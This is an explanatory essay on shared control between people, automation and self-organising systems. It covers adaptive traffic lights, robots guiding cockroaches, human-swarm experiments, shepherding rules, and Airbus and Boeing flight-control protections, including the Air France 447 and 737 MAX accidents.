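Without such a roof, delegation quickly gains a numerical advantage. Suppose a town has 16 crossroads, and either the north–south or the east–west traffic may be heavier at each. There are 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible patterns. If Ashby's condition holds, a control room with 20 stored plans cannot reduce these to fewer than 3,277 outcomes, most of them presumably bad. But if each set of lights can favour either direction, the 16 sets together have 65,536 responses, and no one has to list them. Under Ashby's condition, the control room has too few plans to respond correctly to every pattern, but the law does not guarantee that the lights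 will choose the right responses.

The other way to satisfy the law is to reduce the variety of whatever needs control. The signs in the metro did this by making passengers' movements more alike. But a controller whose parts are all alike can do fewer things. Gershenson compares ten identical agents that can each do the same ten tasks with ten specialists that can do a hundred between them. The identical agents can cover for one another, though, whereas the specialists lose a tenth of their abilities whenever one fails.

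### Traffic lights without a timetable

Traffic is a good test of delegation because it can be compared with the usual form of central command, the green wave. Planners set each light to turn green a little after the one before it, so that a car at the expected speed meets only green lights. This fails when traffic does not match the forecast, and in heavy traffic the wave moves faster than the cars. Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2011), in *Self-organizing traffic lights at multiple-street intersections*, point out that there is also no practical general method for recalculating the best timing, because the time needed grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

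In 2005 Gershenson proposed a local rule in *Self-Organizing Traffic Lights*. At each time step, a set of lights counts the cars approaching or waiting at its red light and adds the number to a running total. When the total reaches a threshold, the lights change and the total resets to zero. With Gershenson's threshold of 41, a single car would get a green light after 41 steps and a group of five after nine.

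This produces order across the grid. A lone car waits, other cars join it, and they form a platoon that triggers the next light sooner, often before reaching it. Crossing platoons can use the gaps between platoons. The lights never communicate with one another, but they affect one another through the cars they release. Gershenson writes that lights and cars "co-control" each other, because cars turn the lights green and red lights stop the cars.

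In heavy traffic, the basic rule fails badly. The total reaches the threshold almost at once, the lights keep changing, and traffic flows worse than if each set of lights had a fixed cycle that started at random. Gershenson therefore added two safeguards. One is a minimum green time. The other keeps the lights from cutting off the last few cars of a platoon, although they may divide a long one. The lights change only if

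$$\kappa \ge \theta, \qquad \varphi \ge \varphi_{\min}, \qquad \text{and not } 1 \le g \le \mu$$

where *κ* is the running total, *θ* the threshold, *φ* the time since the last change and *g* the number of cars within a short distance *ω* of the green light. Gershenson set the minimum green time at 20 steps, *ω* at four car lengths and *μ* at three cars.

The designer chooses only the rule and these four numbers. Nobody decides when a particular light changes, how long it stays green or how large the platoons become. Even the choice of rule was partly luck, since Gershenson found the basic version through a programming error, and the rule about platoons came from misunderstanding a colleague's suggestion.

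In a simulated grid of ten streets by ten, with cars entering, turning and leaving, the full rule raised average speed by about 30 percent over fixed timing, halved the number of stopped cars and cut average waiting time to about a seventh. In *Self-organizing Traffic Lights*, Cools, Gershenson and D'Hooghe then simulated a real four-lane avenue in Brussels, using the city's hourly traffic counts and the timing of its existing green wave. Waiting times fell by half on average, and trips along the avenue took about a quarter less time. These figures come from the best settings found, but the rule also beat the green wave over a wide range of other settings.

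Gershenson and Rosenblueth later used a version with six rules. One new rule turns a light red if stationary cars block the road just beyond it, and another turns all the lights at a junction red if every exit is blocked. In a very simple model of city traffic, this version came close to the theoretical optimum, at which every junction works as well as it would alone. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) connects the result to Ashby's law. The lights' behaviour was at least as complex as the traffic's at almost every traffic density, and the lights performed worst at the densities where their behaviour was less complex.

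Gershenson's rule has done less well in independent tests. *LightSim* (Su and Deng, 2026) tested a simplified version, which extends a green light while cars are still approaching. In one test on a grid of 16 junctions, it let through 15,833 vehicles, against 18,056 for fixed timing. On street maps of six cities, it came first only in San Francisco. A green wave came first in Shanghai, and MaxPressure in the other four. MaxPressure gives the green light to the direction with the biggest difference between the queue before the junction and the queue after it. It is also a local rule, so local rules did best in five of the six cities.

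### Intervening only when necessary

Gershenson's four numbers stay the same all day, although the best threshold depends on how much traffic there is. A person or a machine could watch the whole system and adjust them. Organic computing, a branch of computer engineering inspired by living things, has a standard design for this. An observer measures what the system is doing and summarises it in a few indicators. A controller compares these with bounds that people have set, and intervenes only when the system leaves them. It then changes a rule, a parameter or part of the environment, and the parts reorganise themselves.

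The observer and controller sit on top of a system that already runs, unlike an ordinary feedback controller such as a thermostat, which is part of the machinery and has to keep working. As Kreyssig and Dittrich (2011) explain in *Emergent Control*, the system can carry on if they stop, but it loses its ability to adapt. The design therefore addresses the worry that nobody is watching a self-organising system, without returning to command. Its weakness is that people have to choose the indicators and the bounds. The controller will miss any trouble that the indicators do not measure, and it acts only after something has gone out of bounds. Choosing a good correction is also hard. Gershenson tried to make the lights adjust their own settings to traffic density and called his first results discouraging.

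A simpler arrangement puts the bounds into each part. Stefan Lämmer and Dirk Helbing, who work on traffic as a physical system, combined two rules in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks* (2008). Normally each junction gives the green light to the stream that can get the most cars through per second, after allowing for the time lost in switching. A stabilising rule overrides this when too many cars are waiting in some stream. The limit is

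$$n^{\text{crit}} = Q\,T_{\text{avg}}\,\frac{T_{\max}-z}{T_{\max}-T_{\text{avg}}}$$

where *Q* is the rate at which cars arrive, *z* is the time since the stream last had a turn, and the two *T*'s are the wanted and the maximum waiting times. Suppose these are 180 and 240 seconds and a car arrives every ten seconds. Just after a turn, it would take a queue of 72 cars to trigger the override. After three minutes it takes 18, which is how many will have arrived by then, and after four minutes any car at all is enough. A quiet side street can thus lose every contest for efficiency and still get its turn.

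The two rules work better together than either does alone. The efficient rule gives the shortest travel times at any one junction, but across a network it lets queues grow until they block the junctions behind them. *Slower but Faster* (Dailisan, Akbarzadeh and Helbing, 2026) tested a descendant of the combined method on an irregular network with three times the normal traffic and regular surges. About 18,500 vehicles per run finished their trips, compared with about 14,000 under fixed timing.

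The method has also worked on a real street, the Tribschenstrasse in Lucerne. The city's administration, Stadt Luzern (2020), reported shorter waits for all road users on every weekday, with no loss to the buses. The gains were largest outside rush hour. The city decided to keep the system and to consider other sites. Karrer, Bartsch and colleagues (2021) also reported a clear improvement in *Praxistest in Luzern zeigt*, but Lämmer and the city's own project leader co-wrote the paper. One street is also a weak test of a method whose main promise is coordination across a network.

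### Where steering fails

A self-organising system can settle into the wrong attractor and stay there. Dailisan and colleagues also simulated networks in which roundabouts replaced all the traffic lights. Drivers followed one local rule, giving way to cars already on the roundabout, and for most levels of traffic these networks had the shortest delays of all. But on the irregular network, once average traffic reached about 3.1 times its normal level, the circling cars blocked one another and nobody could find a gap. Although every driver still obeyed the rule, the jam could not clear, and flow on an average road fell from about 260 vehicles an hour to about 20.

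Escaping such a state requires a different channel. Traffic lights can interrupt a stream of cars that a roundabout would let circle forever. With roundabouts at only the eight most central junctions and ordinary lights at the rest, the network no longer collapsed, probably because the lights held back some of the traffic. Zurich already uses lights this way to limit the number of cars entering its inner city. Lucerne plans to replace seven roundabouts.

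People cannot always predict which attractor a system will settle into. Gershenson argues that interactions produce information that was not there at the start, so often the only way to learn what a system will do is to let it run or simulate every step. He advises trying things cautiously and continuing to adapt. That is sensible for signs on a station platform, which staff can take down the next morning, but less helpful where the first mistake cannot be undone. The researchers in the metro did not expect the queues, which were welcome, and they had no better way of foreseeing a harmful result.

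Slow response is more complicated, because a self-organising system may itself react very fast. Kreyssig and Dittrich simulated a container with 10,000 cells and a target of 2,500 molecules. In one version, molecules appeared and vanished in every cell with fixed probabilities, and the total reached the target almost at once and stayed near it. In the other, a central controller counted the molecules on one side and added or removed them on the other. It needed at least 20 steps to come close and kept overshooting, because molecules had to drift across the container before its corrections affected the count. The local version was faster but needed many more operations, because it constantly destroyed and replaced molecules.

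So the delay comes mainly from the distance between where someone acts and where the effect is needed. An operator who steers a swarm through one leader, or a city that holds back cars at its edge, faces much the same delay as the central controller, while trains that correct themselves do not. Gershenson reports a simulation of a 15-minute breakdown on a metro line. Trains that adjusted their distance to the trains in front and behind recovered within half an hour. Under the existing method, the line did not recover by itself, and in practice staff need an hour or more to restore it.

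Finally, steering requires a model of the system, even when nobody can solve its equations. In another of Kreyssig and Dittrich's simulations, objects copy themselves with small changes and gather into clusters. The user wants a certain number of clusters, but no object contains information about clusters, and no known formula gives the number. Kreyssig and Dittrich ran the simulation with populations of many sizes, plotted how many clusters each produced, and used the graph to look up the population size they needed. The method is practical, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

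Su and Deng's tests show how much a missing detail can matter. On a single simulated junction, MaxPressure with a minimum green time of five seconds produced an average delay of 1.1 seconds. When they added random arrivals and the two seconds drivers take to get moving after a light turns green, the delay rose to 40.7 seconds, because the rule changed the lights so often that no traffic could pass at full speed for more than half the time. With a minimum green time of 15 seconds, the delay was about half a second.

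## What have experiments with animal groups and robot swarms shown?

Nobody can rewrite the rules a cockroach follows, as engineers can for each traffic light, so anyone who wants to steer a group of cockroaches has to work with the rules they already have. A team of biologists and roboticists did this with four small robots and measured the insects' behaviour closely enough to explain why it worked.

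### Four robots among the cockroaches

In *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices* (2007), Halloy, Sempo and colleagues put either 16 American cockroaches or 12 cockroaches and four robots into a round arena one metre across and filmed them for three hours. Two plastic discs covered in red film hung just above the floor as shelters, each big enough for the whole group. Cockroaches avoid light and seek company, so a group often ends up resting together under one disc.

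The robots were the size of a matchbox and did not look like insects. Cockroaches recognise one another by smell, so the researchers wrapped each robot in filter paper soaked in the chemicals that coat a cockroach's body, at the strength found on a live one. Cockroaches stayed in contact with a scented robot for 7.5 seconds on average, compared with 9.5 seconds with another cockroach and 2.5 seconds with an unscented robot.

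Cockroaches find shelters by wandering about, and they enter light and dark ones equally often. The difference lies in how soon they leave, which also depends on how many others are there:

$$Q = \frac{\theta}{1+\rho\left(\dfrac{x+\beta r}{S}\right)^{n}}$$

*Q* is the chance per second that a given cockroach leaves, so its average stay is 1/*Q*. The top of the fraction, *θ*, is the leaving rate before company has any effect, which is 0.44 per second under a dark disc and 0.544 under a lighter one. On the bottom, *x* is the number of cockroaches under the disc, including the one in question, and *r* is the number of robots. *β* is the number of cockroaches that one robot counts as, and the researchers chose the strength of the scent to make it 1. *S* is the number of cockroaches that fit under the disc, about 30. The last two numbers describe how much company matters. *ρ* is 4,193, and *n*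 is 2, which means that doubling the company cuts the leaving rate to about a quarter.

A cockroach alone under the dark disc has a leaving rate of 0.44 ÷ (1 + 4,193 × (1/30)²), or 0.078 per second, so it stays for 13 seconds on average. Alone under the lighter disc, it would stay for 10, so its preference for the dark adds less than three seconds. If four robots are already resting under the lighter disc when it arrives, it becomes part of a group of five. Its leaving rate there falls to 0.0046 per second, and its average stay rises to more than three and a half minutes. That gives a second cockroach time to arrive, which lengthens everyone's stay again. Once all 12 cockroaches and the four robots are there, the average stay is about 37 minutes. A cockroach that wanders off may find the dark disc, but if it is alone there, it will leave again after 13 seconds on average.

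Either shelter can therefore be an attractor, and early chance meetings strongly influence which one the group chooses. The researchers first offered two equally dark discs. Groups of cockroaches settled on one of them in 20 of 30 trials, and mixed groups of cockroaches and robots did so in 28 of 30. The mixed groups may have settled on one disc more often because the robots found shelters over three times as fast as the insects, so a cluster could form around them early.

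Then the researchers made one disc lighter. Among the cockroach groups that made a choice, 27 percent chose the lighter disc. For the mixed groups, the researchers swapped two numbers in the robots' program so that the robots preferred the lighter disc. These groups chose it in 61 percent of cases, although only a quarter of their members were robots. In the other 39 percent, the cockroaches drew the robots to the darker disc. Each percentage is based on only about 22 choices, so the figures are rough. Simulations with the same equations gave 60 percent for mixed groups but only 11 percent for cockroaches alone.

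The robots could end up under the dark disc, even though they were programmed to prefer the lighter one, because the length of their stays followed the same kind of equation as the cockroaches', with different parameter values. By that equation, a robot alone under the lighter disc stays for just under two minutes, while a robot that joins 12 cockroaches under the dark disc stays for about 48 minutes.

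This is shared influence, because the researchers chose what the robots preferred, but nobody decided where a particular group would settle. That depended on which individuals met. In a separate test, the researchers put a motionless scented robot under one disc, and in about two thirds of trials at least 80 percent of the cockroaches ended up there. In that test, the researchers chose the shelter themselves when they placed the robot.

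The sharing had limits, though. The cockroaches could influence where a robot rested but not what it preferred, while the researchers could change its preferences between trials. The researchers could also have turned the robots back into lures by programming them to ignore the cockroaches. The cockroaches did not know that anyone was steering them, which would matter more with a group of people.

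Researchers have since tried the method on other animals. Newly hatched chicks form an attachment to almost any moving object they see in their first hours. The magazine Nautilus describes how Halloy and the roboticist Francesco Mondada showed such chicks a beeping, hen-sized cylinder. About 60 percent of 213 chicks followed it closely, some so closely that the team fitted a bumper to keep them out of its wheels. A robotic fish painted to attract zebrafish drove away mosquitofish, perhaps because its colours resembled those of a predator. The same signal can therefore attract one species and repel another, so designers have to find out which signals matter to the animal they want to guide.

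### When a person takes the controls

The cockroach robots needed no operator, but many planned robot swarms will have one, and an operator can make a swarm perform worse. In *Human-Swarm Interaction* (2013), Kolling, Sycara and colleagues gave 32 people a series of five-minute missions with 50 to 200 simulated robots. Items of information appeared at random on a map and lost value until robots came close enough to collect them. Some participants drew a box around a group of robots and chose a behaviour for it, such as "come", "stop" or "deploy" (spread out). The others placed beacons, and any robot within a beacon's range adopted the behaviour set for it.

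The researchers ran the same missions with no operator, using several sets of rules. Under the simplest, the robots wandered at random, as they would have if the operator had never touched the controls. Under another, they wandered but also headed for any item they sensed. The table shows what share of all the information 100 robots collected on average.

| Map | People selecting robots | People placing beacons | Random wandering | Wandering and seeking | Best rules without an operator |
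|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 49% | 38% | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Two rooms | 38% | 33% | 44% | 49% | 53% |
| Scattered obstacles | 36% | 31% | 34% | 40% | 60% |
| Rooms and corridors | 35% | 30% | 29% | 30% | 42% |
| Mixed obstacles, not shown in advance | 37% | 34% | 35% | 33% | 61% |

In open space, the robots would have done better without the participants. Obstacles narrowed the gap. Between the open map and the one with rooms and corridors, the score for people selecting robots fell by 14 points, while the score for wandering and seeking fell by 38. People adapted better to obstacles in the sense that their scores fell less, but on the last three maps they were not reliably ahead of random wandering. Two sets of rules, in which the robots spread out by moving away from walls and from one another, beat the participants on every map.

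The comparison somewhat favours the machines. The researchers wrote those rules for this specific task, but they gave people only general-purpose behaviours because designers often can't foresee what a real mission will require. Practice also helped. An operator who had worked on the system collected 72 percent on the open map by selecting robots.

People found larger swarms harder to control. As the number of robots rose from 50 to 200, the average score fell from 37 to 31 percent with selection and from 39 to 27 percent with beacons. Each robot in a larger swarm was less capable, so the swarm's total ability stayed about the same. The average score of swarms without an operator hardly changed. Kolling and colleagues found that people gave a larger swarm no more commands than a smaller one, and that each command affected more robots, which made it less precise.

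In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (2019), Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall tested whether giving the operator less influence would help. They simulated 100 robots that behaved like honeybees looking for a nest. The robots explored, returned to a hub, recruited others to the sites they had found, and moved once all the robots at the hub agreed. Without an operator, they chose the best site in 34 percent of runs. When an operator, one of 36 participants, placed beacons to attract them, they chose it in 50 to 69 percent, depending on how much influence the operator had.

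The best amount of influence depended on how accurate the participants' information was. When their map was accurate, those who could place one beacon at a time got the swarm to the best site in 11 of 12 runs, but those who could place eight did so in only 6 of 12. In four of those six failures, the swarm never reached agreement. When the map gave the wrong quality for most or all of the sites, participants with one beacon succeeded in 7 of 12 runs and those with eight in 11 of 12. People with more beacons explored more and checked the map's information. With only 12 runs per condition, this reversal needs a larger test.

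The researchers had expected the best results from a third arrangement, in which software limited how many robots an operator could call out in one direction before some of them returned. This had worked best with simulated operators, one of which kept pushing for whatever site the map marked as best. With real people it came last, at 50 percent. Real operators changed their minds when the robots' reports contradicted the map, and the software probably made it harder for them to act on what they had learned.

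### When it is better to wait

Operators who keep placing beacons can stop a swarm from settling. Researchers call it "neglect benevolence" when a swarm does better if its operator waits before giving the next command. With a team of independent robots, by contrast, the usual worry is that each robot does worse the longer its operator ignores it.

*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) uses a simulation to show why it can help to wait before sending a new command. An operator tells 40 robots which way to go, but each robot misjudges the direction by a random amount. Every two seconds, each robot turns towards the average heading of itself and its neighbours, so the errors gradually cancel out until a new command brings them back. Averaging the headings of nine robots with independent errors, for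 example, typically cuts the error to a third.

The researchers asked 21 people to find targets with this swarm. In one condition, commands took ten seconds to reach the robots, and news of the result took another ten to return. With these delays, people gave about 18 commands on average instead of 28, and the swarm held together better, but they found fewer targets, 16.7 compared with 19.9. When the display showed where each robot would probably be by the time a command took effect, they found 18.9 and still gave few commands. The experiment therefore only partly supports the idea, because interrupting the swarm less made it more cohesive but did not help people find more targets.

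*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that neglect benevolence exists in a class of linear systems and gives a method for calculating the best moment to intervene. People are not good at judging that moment unaided, but *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, 2015) reports that they can learn to approach it, especially with a display that shows how close the swarm is to agreement.

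Experienced operators seem to wait before acting, even without a calculation. In *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness* (2016), Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues asked people to gather 25 simulated robots into one cluster in an arena that two walls divided into three connected areas. The walls blocked the robots' view, so when the robots tried to gather by themselves, the largest cluster after ten minutes contained 42 percent of them on average. The operators could connect to only one robot at a time and had no view from above. Three experts from the team that had built the system waited 43 seconds on average before acting. Meanwhile, the robots formed small clusters, each of which the experts could lead as a unit. In their three rounds of trials, the experts gathered 76, 80 and 99 percent of the robots. Untrained people began after about five seconds and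 did no better than a program that gave random commands.

The experts also knew the system far better and spent more of their time checking the robots' sensors, so the waiting alone can't explain the difference. A view from above made an even bigger difference to beginners. Those who had one gathered 90 percent on their first attempt, but only 49 percent when they lost it in the next trial, so watching the whole swarm once had taught them little about how to guide it without that view.

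### Herding animals that stop running away

A sheepdog has the overview and patience that these beginners lacked. In 2014, Strömbom and colleagues published a rule by which a single dog either collects strays or drives the flock. In simulations with up to 150 animals, the rule always worked as long as each animal was drawn towards at least 53 percent of the others. If the animals paid attention to far fewer neighbours, the flock split into stable subgroups and the dog usually failed. It helped if the dog dealt with nearby animals first, but a dog that did this with 201 animals brought them all in on only 56 of 100 attempts, and sometimes got stuck between two groups.

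The researchers suggested using the rule to bring a swarm of robots back to base after a job. Engineers had previously given swarms leaders, or assumed that every robot could sense the right direction. A robot shepherd would be simpler, because the other robots would only have to keep together and avoid the shepherd. The researchers also proposed using the rule to contain oil spills and to guide people out of smoky rooms, but they tested neither.

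Work from 2025 and 2026 addresses some of the weaknesses. In *Re-Solving the Shepherding Problem*, Strömbom, Hoitt and Cloud (2026) examine what happens when some animals follow the shepherd instead of fleeing. In their simulations with 46 animals, herding alone failed if there were any followers, because they kept the shepherd from staying behind the flock. Leading alone failed if any animals fled. Adding one rule solved both problems. If the nearest animal is coming closer, the shepherd walks towards the target and lets it follow; otherwise it herds. This worked for every mixture of followers and fleers, and also when individuals switched between the two at random, although frequent switching made the task take much longer.

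The extra rule matters because real animals can get used to a robot and stop fearing it, which leaves a shepherd that relies on fear with no influence. A shepherd that can also lead may still succeed, and it needs no information about why the animals are following. The paper gives the example of seabirds, which sometimes mob drones. A drone might lead them away from a place by letting them chase it.

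Other recent studies have used real robots, but in small numbers. In *Multi-Robot Cooperative Herding through Backstepping Control Barrier Functions* (July 2025), three robots herded three others in a five-metre square. Conditions were much easier than in a field, because a motion-capture system tracked every robot and a central station sent commands 20 times a second. *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a harder case, in which two robots kept trying to enter a protected area. Six defenders formed a line in front of it, pushed forward and closed a ring around the attackers after 23 seconds.

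Tracking each animal becomes impractical in very large groups. *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (2026) sets out a method that instead describes the group by its density, much like a fluid. The designer works out how the density should change and then translates that change into movements for a few herders.

In the virtual herding game that Yadav and colleagues built, players reported a lower workload with the sheepdog-style commands than with the joystick, but 14 of the 24 said their ideal controls would combine the commands with direct steering. One player liked the commands but thought the dog circled the flock too tightly and wanted a button to adjust the distance. Barca (2026) reports in *A review of human swarm interaction* that one person has supervised as many as 174 ground and air vehicles outside the laboratory. Barca lists delays, jammed radio links and trust as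 unsolved problems.

### What the guides had in their favour

In all these experiments, the researchers had a usable model of the group. Halloy and colleagues recorded more than 1,500 entries into shelters to estimate a single number in their model. Such models can fail easily. In the 2026 herding study, one animal that follows instead of fleeing is enough to defeat a shepherd whose rule assumes that animals flee. Even in that study, the simulated animals switched between the two behaviours at random, whereas an animal that gets used to a robot is learning from what the robot does.

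The goals were also simple. The group had to end up under one disc, in a pen or at the best site, and an observer could tell at once whether it had. The goal stayed the same throughout a trial, and the guided group did not help choose it. It would be much harder to know when to intervene in a task with conflicting aims, or in one whose success only becomes clear years later.

Finally, the guide usually understood more than the group it guided. A cockroach does not compare the two shelters, and a simulated sheep has no information about where the pen is. When Kapellmann-Zafra and colleagues took away the operators' overview, beginners lost nearly all their useful influence. The participants with the mislabelled maps are a partial exception, because their robots had better information about the sites than they did. They could still guide the swarm well because the robots reported what they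 found and had no aim that a false report would serve. The two attacking robots did have a contrary aim, and the researchers used three defenders for each attacker.

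## Do people and machines do better when they share the controls?

The sheep and robots in these experiments mostly had less information than whoever guided them. A pilot and a flight computer are more evenly matched. The computer reacts faster and does not tire, but it works only from its sensors, while the pilot can look out of the window.

Kelly's test case in *Out of Control* was the airline pilot and the autopilot. By his account, engineers built autopilots that could land a jumbo jet, then asked pilots to watch them. The pilots got bored, missed details and had to handle emergencies unprepared. So Airbus reversed the roles in the A320 of 1988, where the computer watches the pilot. Pilots joked that the computer was like a dog that would bite them if they touched the controls, and that their only job was to feed it. Kelly expected the computer to become a co-pilot, with much of its work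 beyond the pilot's control, and predicted that planes would fly by co-control.

### What an A320 pilot can and cannot do

Kelly wrote that the A320 would not bank more than 67 degrees or point its nose more than 30 degrees up or down, and that it had no override. He is right about the bank, but SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an aviation safety reference, gives the nose limits as 30 degrees up and 15 down. That article mainly describes the larger A330, but FlyByWire's *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, a flight simulator manual, gives the same figures for the A320.

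The most important limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Even if an A320 pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computers won't let the angle exceed a set maximum. On a Boeing 777, the controls get heavier near a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it. A 777 pilot can also disconnect the main flight computers with a switch. In Aviation Today (1999), Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot and an official of the American pilots' union, supported the case for Boeing's approach by pointing out that pulling too hard may damage a plane, but less than flying into the ground would. The case for Airbus's approach is that pilots can immediately pull as hard as possible without fearing a stall.

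A320 pilots can override the stall protection, but not with the stick. On 5 November 2014, an A321, a longer version of the A320, was climbing on autopilot when it suddenly pitched down and descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute before the crew stopped it, as AIN's *Airbus AD Revisited* (2015) reports. None of the 109 people aboard was hurt. According to an order from the American aviation regulator, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015), ice had jammed two of the plane's angle-of-attack sensors. The stall protection activates at a smaller angle as the plane flies faster relative to the speed of sound, so a frozen reading that was harmless at first came to indicate a stall. The computers then pitched the nose down, and in the worst case even pulling the stick fully back could not have stopped them.

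The crew can overrule the computers only by switching off units that supply their air data. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* reports that the crew disabled the protection by switching off one unit. The system had already rejected another, so it fell back to "alternate law", a reduced set of rules. The FAA then required flight manuals to include a similar procedure, in which pilots turn off two of the three units if the nose keeps dropping despite full back stick.

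The same protection both helped and hindered the captain who landed US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River in January 2009. Geese had disabled both engines of his A320, but everyone aboard survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that he improved the outcome by starting the auxiliary power unit, which kept the protections working. But when he pulled back on the stick just before touchdown to raise the nose, the stall protection held the nose down, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*. The NTSB asked for pilots to learn how the protection can change the plane's response to the stick.

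Airbus (2023) says that accidents from loss of control in flight have fallen by 89 percent for the latest generations of airliners with such protections. But the figure compares whole generations of aircraft, which differ in many other ways. Airbus also counts the Boeing 777, whose pilots can exceed the limits, among the protected types, so the figure cannot show whether it is better to let pilots do so.

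### The ironies of automation

Kelly's complaint that people monitor badly was an old one. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers of automated plants automate what they can because they think operators are unreliable, and leave operators the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. The operators must also check that the machine is working properly, although it was installed because it does the job better than they do. They get little practice, yet must take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest.

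*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) collects the evidence on such problems. The evidence on loss of skill is mixed. In an experiment from the 1950s, people who had learned to keep a model plane level did worse after a break of one or two years, but recovered in about 15 minutes. An airline can arrange that much time in a simulator, but a pilot in an emergency may not have it. Studies of real pilots have found only correlations. In one, short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, but the two groups also flew different aircraft.

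The evidence is clearer that people change their behaviour when a machine helps them. Captains sailed faster once their ships had radar, and drivers in a simulator sped up when they had cruise control that kept its distance from the car in front. Reliable automation can also make people slower to act. In one experiment, drivers braked later after using automation that had always worked than after using automation that worked half the time. But a driver who wants to stay alert can sometimes notice more with automation, because they have less else to do.

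### Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people aboard. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French investigators, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched from normal law to alternate law, in which they no longer prevent a stall. The probes recovered within about a minute, but the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed, stalled and fell. It hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

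In normal law, a pilot can hold the stick back without stalling the plane, but in alternate law the same movement can cause a stall, and the stick feels no different. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) had already pointed out that Airbus sticks are spring-loaded and give pilots feedback only about their own inputs. The stall warning made things worse. At very low speeds the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, so the warning stopped although the plane was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

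The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had a different cause. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which tilts the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack is too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on Lion Air Flight 610 that sensor read 21 degrees too high, according to the Indonesian investigators' final report (2019). The software pushed the nose down and the captain brought it back up more than twenty times before the plane dived into the sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Neither the flight manuals nor the pilots' training had covered MCAS.

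The pilots could have stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down by using two switches that cut power to the tail's motor. A different crew had used them the day before, when the same plane had the same fault, and landed safely. After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines about the switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them in March 2019, but the plane was by then flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. They evidently restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. An override is therefore of limited use if it comes too late or if the pilots are not strong enough to do what it leaves to them. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors, acts only once per event and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back.

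On Flight 447 the automation handed control back to the pilots at a bad moment. In the first 737 MAX crash, in Indonesia, it used authority that the crew did not know it had. Giving pilots more power would have helped that crew only if they had known what they were fighting. It would not have helped the pilots of Flight 447, who already had nearly full control.

### A car that handles like a horse

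Flemisch and his colleagues at NASA wanted automation that would neither take over completely nor hand everything back at once. They asked readers to imagine a cyclist in a crowded park who has to stop whenever he looks at his map. A mounted policeman can look away while riding, because his horse will not walk into a tree. They based their model of automation, the "H-metaphor", on the horse and rider.

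On a tight rein, the rider controls the horse closely, as in dressage. On a loose rein, the horse picks its own path while the rider does something else, such as roping cattle. The rider still feels what the horse is doing and can tighten the rein at any time. A horse that is unsure where to go may slow down, look for a clear path and try to get its rider's attention. Flemisch and colleagues wanted vehicles to become more cautious in the same way, and to reach a safe state by themselves if the driver was incapacitated. The autopilot on Flight 447 had no such intermediate stage.

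They acknowledged the metaphor's limits. Riding takes a lot of training, and they thought it was too early to expect a machine as intelligent as a horse. Horses also rank their riders. If a rider seems uncertain, the horse may rank itself higher and decide whose lead to follow, especially in danger. The metaphor therefore leaves open whether the person or the machine should make the final decision.

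Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues applied the idea to aircraft in *Application of the H-Mode, a Design and Interaction Concept*. To find out what people expected of such a vehicle, they gave volunteers a control stick linked to a second stick behind a curtain, where a colleague played the part of the horse. They also proposed limiting how far ahead pilots could program the plane, even if the technology allowed more, so that pilots would have something to do at regular intervals.

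Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, tested ten drivers in a simulator with a force-feedback stick instead of a steering wheel. In "tight rein" mode, the stick nudged them towards the middle of the lane. In "loose rein" mode, it pushed much harder, and drivers added only a little force in bends and to accelerate. In fully automated mode, they could let go. With more automation, drivers kept to the lane more precisely and had more attention to spare. They completed an average of 6.6 visual search tasks when driving manually and 35.2 when the car drove itself.

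At the end of the last run, the automation failed in a bend and an alarm sounded. All five drivers who had been in the fully automated mode left the road, while all five on a loose rein stayed on it, although some briefly crossed into the opposite lane. Flemisch and colleagues call the data preliminary, and ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate. Participants had rated the fully automated mode highly, but only before it failed.

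A later version measured how tightly the driver gripped the stick. A firm grip selected the tight rein and a relaxed grip selected the loose rein. On suitable roads, letting go handed all the driving to the car. Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues, in *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, report that 20 young drivers rated the loose rein the most comfortable mode, at an average of 6.1 out of 7. The drivers felt safer with it than with the tight rein, and they enjoyed having more to do than when the car drove itself. They gave an average of 5.35 when asked whether they generally knew which mode they were in, but their answers varied widely, and mode confusion is dangerous even if it affects only a few drivers.

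Baltzer and colleagues also describe a basic problem with sharing control. If the driver wants to pass an obstacle on the left and the automation wants to pass it on the right, averaging their commands steers the car into the obstacle. Their system therefore negotiates with the driver through vibrations and growing counterforce. If the driver does nothing in a very critical situation, the system takes control from the driver and brakes or swerves by itself.

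### Sharing or trading the wheel

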